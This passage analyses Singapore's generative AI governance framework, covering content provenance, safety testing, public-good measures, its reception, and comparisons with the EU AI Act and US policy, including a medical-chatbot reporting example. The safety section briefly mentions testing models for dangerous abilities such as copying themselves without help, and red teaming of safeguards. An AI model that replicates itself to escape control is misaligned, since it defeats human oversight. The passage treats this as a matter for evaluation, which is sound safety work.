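The framework discusses two ways to show whether a picture, video or recording came from AI. One is digital watermarking, such as Google DeepMind's SynthID, which embeds information in the content for software to detect. In 2024 only the company that added a watermark could read it, so a news site would have needed a separate detector for each AI company.

Cryptographic provenance is a protected record of a file's origin and edits. A coalition that includes Adobe and Microsoft is developing C2PA, an open standard for such records. BSA, whose members include both companies, backed the standard in its comments on the draft.

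Online tools can remove provenance information, and so can some platforms when a user uploads a file, so a missing label doesn't show whether AI made the content. A forger might also misuse the labelling technology to make a fake look authentic. Accurate labels can still mislead if they don't distinguish a photograph with one retouched corner from an image that AI generated entirely. IMDA and the Foundation want publishers to display provenance details, the industry to agree on which edits need a label, and the public to learn how to check them.

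IMDA's later guidance on generative AI does not fill this gap in content provenance. The Starter Kit is for applications that produce text, and the Chatbot Info Card describes a chatbot but does not mark its output.

### Safety and alignment research

IMDA and the Foundation divide alignment research into training better models and checking them afterwards. In one training method, an AI system rates a model's answers using rules that people write. This reduces the need for human ratings but has its own drawbacks. After training, researchers can test whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help. They can also use mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to find the source of bad behaviour.

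Companies do most of this research, so IMDA and the Foundation want national safety institutes to share the work. Singapore's Digital Trust Centre opened in 2022 with S$50 million in initial funding. The country now also has an AI Safety Institute, which tests models for safety risks and helped develop the starter kit for agents.

Later projects included a red teaming exercise on whether models' safeguards hold up in the languages and cultures of the Asia-Pacific region (Rajah & Tann Asia, *Singapore Launches New AI Safety Initiatives at Global AI Action Summit*). In June 2026, Singapore and Microsoft agreed to explore ways of testing the most advanced models (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). These projects concern testing models, not new methods of training them to be safer.

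### AI for public good

The last dimension, AI for public good, is the broadest. Most of its proposals are general, such as teaching people to use chatbots safely, sharing data between government agencies and redesigning jobs.

The most visible follow-up has been on access. IMDA supports a national programme that has produced language models for Southeast Asia, including SEA-LION and MERaLiON. The first version of MERaLiON had more than 90,000 downloads within about six months, according to PR Newswire. Tech Edition's *IMDA expands AI and cyber support for Singapore enterprises* (2026) reports that IMDA and the Singapore Business Federation also created awards for up to 30 small and medium-sized companies that get measurable results from AI.

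In July 2026, IMDA began a three-year partnership with IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. Singapore Business Review's *IMDA-IAPP pact expands AI governance training* (2026) describes training in AI governance and data protection. The training will help specialists, but it does little for workers whose jobs AI may replace, who were the framework's main concern. In public services, the assurance pilot included a test of the AI assistant on HealthHub, a public health platform.

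To address AI's energy and water use, IMDA and the Foundation recommend using efficient hardware, running data centres on cleaner power and measuring AI's carbon footprint. The Chatbot Info Card does not cover energy or water use.

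## Reception, and comparison with the EU AI Act and US policy

Most early comments on the framework date from the first months of 2024, when it was still a draft. Researchers and trade associations generally welcomed its flexibility. Technology companies were less happy that it cited European law as an example.

### Researchers and industry

*Singapore's Proposal on Global Generative AI Governance* (2024), a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, appeared two weeks after the draft. It praises the draft as a useful blueprint for international discussion, especially for borrowing the idea of shared responsibility from cloud computing and for addressing AI's environmental costs. It is more doubtful about content provenance, because labels will work only if everyone agrees on one tamper-proof standard, and it finds little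 help in the draft on copyright. It also calls for strict requirements on developers to report energy use and emissions, whereas IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation ask developers only to estimate environmental impact "where possible".

CCIA (2024), an American trade association for computer and communications firms, liked that the draft avoided rigid rules but wanted it to be more flexible. It thought discussion of indemnities and insurance was premature while companies' roles were unsettled. It wanted red teaming, which is expensive, to be mandatory only for the most powerful models. It also objected to the advice to download open models from reputable platforms, since IMDA might then have to decide which countries' platforms were reputable.

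CCIA objected mainly to the references to the EU AI Act and two EU liability directives, whose effects nobody yet knew. It asked IMDA and the Foundation to delete them and to follow the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the White House in 2023. It also argued that the AI Act's 15-day deadline for reporting serious incidents was too short for a proper investigation, but the Act lets a company send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

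IMDA and the Foundation kept the European references, the passage on insurance and the advice about reputable platforms. The final text is closer to CCIA's position on two smaller points. It notes that users also have responsibilities, such as obeying terms of use, and that labels for AI-generated content are mainly for images, video and audio.

In *Comments of ACT* (2024), ACT | The App Association, which represents small developers, supports a flexible, cost-effective approach based on risks and outcomes. Cost matters more to these companies because a firm with five employees has to spread the expense of testing and paperwork over far fewer sales than Google does.

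### Doubts about voluntary rules

Allen and colleagues see advantages in Singapore's approach, which can help a small country that imports much of its technology avoid direct conflict with the different rules of the United States, the EU and China. However, they question whether voluntary rules will keep companies accountable as generative AI spreads, and suggest that Singapore consider stronger measures.

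Allen and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison of how well six jurisdictions' policies covered 15 areas of generative AI governance. Singapore was the only one to deal fully with toxic output. But its policies covered five areas only partly and had significant gaps in five others, including users' rights and control. These counts are rough, since Allen and colleagues list control over distribution and access in both groups. The comparison also covers only what governments have written, which may differ from what companies do.

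Allen and colleagues warn that the approach may not work in other Southeast Asian countries, which have different economies, institutions and regulatory cultures. In Singapore, companies know that the government can legislate quickly if voluntary measures fail. Companies would have less reason to follow a copy of the framework in a country whose government lacks that power.

Singapore's ministers do not argue that voluntary guidance will always be enough. In September 2026 Josephine Teo said AI might eventually need layers of safeguards and standards like those in civil aviation (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). The following month she said the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses (CNA, 2026, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*).

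Much of this work concerns AI agents. CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) quotes another minister, Tan Kiat How, as saying that the government is strengthening its frameworks to deal with more autonomous systems. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that Jasmin Lau told Parliament in November that Singapore was working with industry and other countries to develop safeguards and standards for agents. These statements suggest tighter rules for particular uses rather than a general AI law.

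### Influence on later guidance

The framework's clearest influence is on the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The generative AI guide that ASEAN (2025) published in January 2025 has the same nine dimensions in the same order. Like the framework, it recommends shared responsibility modelled on cloud computing and compares disclosure to a food label. It lists the framework as a source and uses Project Moonshot as one of its four case studies.

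ASEAN's guide is for policymakers at the regional level and makes no recommendations to national governments. Most of its proposals are for ASEAN to "explore" measures such as a common understanding of incident reporting or a shared collection of data in regional languages. Member states may apply them voluntarily. Singapore's neighbours endorsed Singapore's categories in the guide, but this was not an independent endorsement because Singapore leads ASEAN's working group on AI governance.

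Singapore itself did not reuse the nine dimensions when it published a framework for AI agents in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes four dimensions:

- choosing suitable tasks and limiting an agent's autonomy, tools and access to data
- making people accountable, with points at which a human must approve an action
- testing and technical controls throughout the agent's life
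- informing and training users so that they can use agents responsibly

The ministry says the agentic AI framework builds on the 2020 framework, as does Rahmat Lim's *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's note on the May 2026 revision. This choice makes sense because the agentic framework, like the 2020 one, advises organisations on how to deploy a technology, while many of the 2024 framework's nine dimensions concern matters that no single company controls, such as copyright policy and international research.

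Singapore is also seeking agreement beyond the region. Tan believes countries with different regulations can still cooperate on evaluation and incident reporting (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). Two days after Tan spoke, Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan addressed the United Nations, where Singapore proposed a framework convention on AI safety. He thought it was too late to ask for a pause in AI development, but he thought new institutions could set safeguards and standards (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*).

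### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission's summary of the law, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and, from December 2026, apps that create sexual images of people without their consent. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan, are legal but must meet strict requirements. Most other systems are subject to few requirements or none. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

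| | Singapore's framework | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding in every member state |
| Who it covers | Governments, developers, deployers and others who choose to follow it | Companies that supply AI in the EU, wherever they are based, and organisations that use it there |
| Documentation | A suggested "food label" | For general-purpose models, technical documentation, information for companies that build on them and a public summary of training data; for high-risk systems, detailed technical files and logs |
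| Serious incidents | Suggested reporting, with no fixed threshold or deadline | For high-risk systems, normally a report within 15 days; for the most capable general-purpose models, a report "without undue delay" |
| AI-generated content | Suggested watermarks and provenance records | Providers must mark it so that software can detect it |
| Penalties | None | Up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices and 3% for most other breaches, with fixed maximums that apply to large companies if higher |

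A Singaporean company that sells a recruitment tool in Germany therefore has to follow the Act, whatever it does about the framework at home.

Not all of these duties apply yet. In mid-2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Rules for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring will start on 2 December 2027, and rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, on 2 August 2028. The 15-day deadline that IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation cite as a reference point is among the postponed rules.

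One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver them by April 2025, but they missed that deadline and a later one. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, since updated). This supports the warning in Singapore's 2023 discussion paper that regulation needs working standards, although the EU started its bans and its rules for general-purpose models without them.

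The postponement did not satisfy those who think the Act is too strict. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time, because the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems remain.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The Act also sets a threshold for extra oversight, whereas IMDA and the Foundation left that decision to policymakers. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The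 amount of computation is easy to measure but only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to get evidence from companies and prove fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. The revised Product Liability Directive, which did become law, covers software, including AI, and lets people claim compensation for injury from a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. In technically very complex cases, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. The new rules cover products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

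### US policy

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's, and federal policy has changed several times since IMDA and the Foundation wrote the framework. The most direct link between Singapore and the US is a crosswalk that IMDA and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in October 2023. It matches the testing framework behind AI Verify to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary. For example, a company that has documented how it checks a loan model for bias under AI Verify can use the crosswalk to see which parts of the NIST framework it has addressed.

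The crosswalk saves companies from doing the same work twice, but it does not give them legal approval in either country. It predates the 2024 framework and does not cover generative AI. NIST did not publish its own guidance on generative AI until July 2024.

IMDA and the Foundation also cited two US policies from 2023. One was the set of voluntary White House commitments that CCIA preferred to European law. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies made these commitments, which included letting outsiders test their models before release. IMDA and the Foundation cited this testing as an example of how third-party testing can build trust.

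The Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI also cites President Biden's executive order on AI for its work on labelling AI-generated content. The order required developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

The Trump administration later made its own voluntary agreement with industry, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026.

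The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors before anyone has settled what those controls must include. Still, this is a firmer commitment to outside scrutiny than Singapore has asked of developers, although a company that misses the deadline will not break any law.

### An example: a medical chatbot

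Suppose a company sells an app whose chatbot assesses symptoms and recommends treatment. The chatbot tells a man with chest pain to rest at home. He delays going to hospital and suffers permanent heart damage, and the company hears about it the next day.

Who has to report this depends mainly on whether the app is a medical device. Singapore, the EU and the US all look at what the maker intends the product to do, and an app for diagnosing illness or recommending treatment usually counts as one. If it does, the rules in the table apply.

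| | Singapore | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | The company that makes, imports, supplies or registers the device | The manufacturer | The manufacturer or importer |
| To whom | Health Sciences Authority | The national authority for medical devices | Food and Drug Administration (FDA); an importer must also tell the manufacturer |
| Deadline for a serious injury | 10 days | 10 days if the serious harm was unanticipated, otherwise 15 | 30 days, or five working days for a manufacturer if urgent action is needed to protect others |
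| If nobody reports it | The company commits an offence under the Health Products Act | National penalties apply, and the authority can restrict or withdraw an unsafe device | The FDA can issue a warning, go to court or have the product seized |

Singapore's deadline is shorter than the usual American one, even though its AI framework is voluntary. The duty comes from the Health Products Act, so it applies whether or not the company follows the framework.

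The EU AI Act currently adds little to the app maker's reporting duties. Its high-risk rules for medical devices do not apply until August 2028. Even then, the app maker will report physical injuries under medical device law and use the AI Act's procedure only for breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination. The framework's 15-day deadline is therefore a poor guide to this case.

The Act may matter more to the company that developed the underlying model. If the model poses systemic risk and contributed to the injury, its developer must report the incident to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models sets a 15-day limit for reporting serious harm to health. A developer that fails to report could be fined up to 3% of its turnover.

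If the man had instead asked a general chatbot that its maker did not intend for medical use, medical device law would probably not apply in any of the three places. In the EU, the developer of a systemic-risk model would still have to report. Singapore's framework and the 2026 US accord are voluntary, so there might be no report to a regulator in either country.

The man could still sue. In the EU, he could use the new product liability rules if the company put the app on the market after 9 December 2026. In the US, his claim would depend largely on state law. Singapore has no product liability statute, as Allen and colleagues point out, so he would have to rely on contract, negligence or consumer sales law. To win a negligence claim, he would need to show that the company was careless and that this caused his injury. IMDA and the Foundation cited the EU directives in the hope that governments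 would address this difficulty.

### Where Singapore law already applies

Other Singaporean laws bind AI companies in a similar way. If the chatbot leaked patients' records, the Personal Data Protection Act could require the company to notify the Personal Data Protection Commission within three days of judging the breach serious enough to report. The commission can fine a large company up to 10% of its annual turnover in Singapore. The Road Traffic Act covers trials of self-driving vehicles. In October 2024, five months after the framework appeared, Parliament also banned realistic deepfakes of candidates during elections.

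Finance and healthcare have their own guidance on AI, according to Xinhua's *Singapore encourages AI chatbot providers to display plain-language "info cards"* (2026). The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in 2018. It later worked with 31 financial institutions on software for checking whether their AI systems follow the principles. The principles are not law, but a bank has more reason to follow them than a retailer has to follow IMDA's framework, because MAS also supervises banks.
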